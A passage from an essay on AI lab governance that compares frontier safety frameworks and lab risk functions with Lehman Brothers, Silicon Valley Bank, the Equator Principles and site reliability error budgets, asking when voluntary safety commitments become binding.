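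Many lab employees took the job because they worried about AI, whereas probably few of Lehman's traders joined because they worried about finance. Lab employees also have unusual bargaining power. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose their employers and do move when they think a firm isn't serious about safety. But employees lose that power over a lab when they resign. After Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he could no longer object from inside, and OpenAI's remaining managers may have found the next argument easier. Concern about AI isn't enough either, because committed staff can work hard on reviews that leave the risk unchanged.

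### Little loss data and doubtful measures

Banks had decades of records on loans that went bad, and Boeing had about fifty years of experience with the 737. AI labs have had few serious accidents to learn from, and each model differs from the last. Barkett and colleagues say that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. This is a small problem for their concept, because people can't deviate from a norm that nobody has set. The closest thing to a norm is each lab's earlier promises, which is one reason to keep old versions of the frameworks.

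The lack of data makes a lab's honest mistakes easier to forgive and a ceremonial function harder to expose.

Lehman's main problem was that executives carried on even though staff had measured many of the risks well enough to know that the bank was over its limits. Its stress tests also had a serious gap, but more power for the risk staff would probably have helped. An AI lab, however, could give its safety team an absolute veto and still release a dangerous model because its tests didn't detect the danger.

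Kroll and colleagues describe a model built to identify the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used each patient's past healthcare costs to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Giving the developers' ethics staff a veto would have changed nothing unless somebody had questioned the use of costs to measure illness.

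Doubtful measures also make a bad result easier to explain away. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank's bonds, and they responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Interest-rate risk is well understood, so outsiders could at least see afterwards what had gone wrong. AI labs are in a worse position on measurement than the banks were, because if a lab changed its test for autonomy after an alarming score, even an expert might be unable to say whether the new test was better.

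Kroll and colleagues would caution against making too much of this, because they think that people exaggerate how new AI is and that older industries also learned to manage technology that surprised its makers. Their argument is strongest for practices such as recording who made a decision and why, which a lab can do even if it understands its model poorly.

### Labs that blame competition openly

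Lehman assured its regulator that its risk limits were binding. Some AI labs have been more candid. Jared Kaplan, for example, said that Anthropic could not make commitments by itself while competitors raced ahead.

Governments can use this candour to work out what kind of rule might help. If a lab would accept a stricter limit provided that its rivals had to accept it too, a law can supply that condition. But competition is also an excuse that outsiders can rarely disprove. Three labs could each sincerely say that they would slow down if the other two did, and none of them would slow down. Competition also leaves some room for delay, since Anthropic managed a six-week delay in November without waiting for anyone. When a lab says that competition prevents it from doing something, a director could ask how long the lab can delay despite competition and how it has used that time.

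### Commitments made for show that became real

So far the worry has been that working safety functions decay. Some sociologists have watched the opposite happen.

András Tilcsik's 2010 study followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a rational method for dividing up money while its officials kept deciding informally. The agency recruited specialists to keep up appearances, but they believed in the method, and as they gained numbers and influence the agency began to use it. If AI labs resemble this agency, hiring people who care about safety matters a great deal, even if the labs first hire them for show.

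A rule that starts to be enforced isn't necessarily a good rule. Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where accountability had been mostly nominal until a new principal enforced it in the classrooms, which caused turmoil among the teachers.

The closest parallel to frontier safety frameworks is the Equator Principles, a voluntary banking standard for limiting the social and environmental harm done by projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched it in June 2003 after campaigns by environmental groups, and seventy institutions had adopted it by September 2011. It was easy for banks to join and to avoid the rules. A consultant told researchers that banks had invented milder risk categories to keep projects out of the strictest one. A representative of a member bank said that banks and their clients tried to restructure the financing so that the standard no longer applied.

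*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) uses 42 interviews and more than 750 documents to study how people talked about the standard. In the early years, banks mostly celebrated how many of them had signed. From about 2007 they talked more about implementing the standard, and repeated demands that their critics had made years before. Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment: a firm that keeps repeating a promise in public finds it increasingly awkward to break it. Staff appointed to handle the standard also pushed their banks to do more, sometimes together with campaigners. Some banks refused to join because they feared that the commitment might "get out of control", so those banks, at least, did not think it was empty.

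But Haack and colleagues relied on what people said in interviews, and they say they have no direct evidence that the gap between policy and practice narrowed at any particular bank. BankTrack, a campaign network that monitors the banks, criticized their draft of a third version of the principles. It complained that the banks were still financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling. BankTrack is hardly neutral, but its complaint is about what the banks financed, which the interviews could not show.

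Entrapment may also work less well on AI labs. The banks shared one standard that no bank could quietly rewrite alone, whereas each lab can change its own framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Labs have also had less time. The banks' language took about four years to change, and the first frontier safety framework is only a little over three years old. California's SB 53 helps by making a lab's voluntary framework legally binding, but this also gives the lab a reason to promise less.

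Kroll and colleagues offer a more encouraging precedent from the technology industry, where software companies accept a binding limit on how much their services can fail. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who keep services running and often work with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the delay, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and leads to a written review.

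They accept it because outages are frequent, easy to measure and expensive for the company. A lab that releases a model without a proper test may lose nothing for years, and other people would bear much of the damage from a disaster. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a firm can bind itself when safety serves its long-term interest, but that otherwise the pressure has to come from outside.
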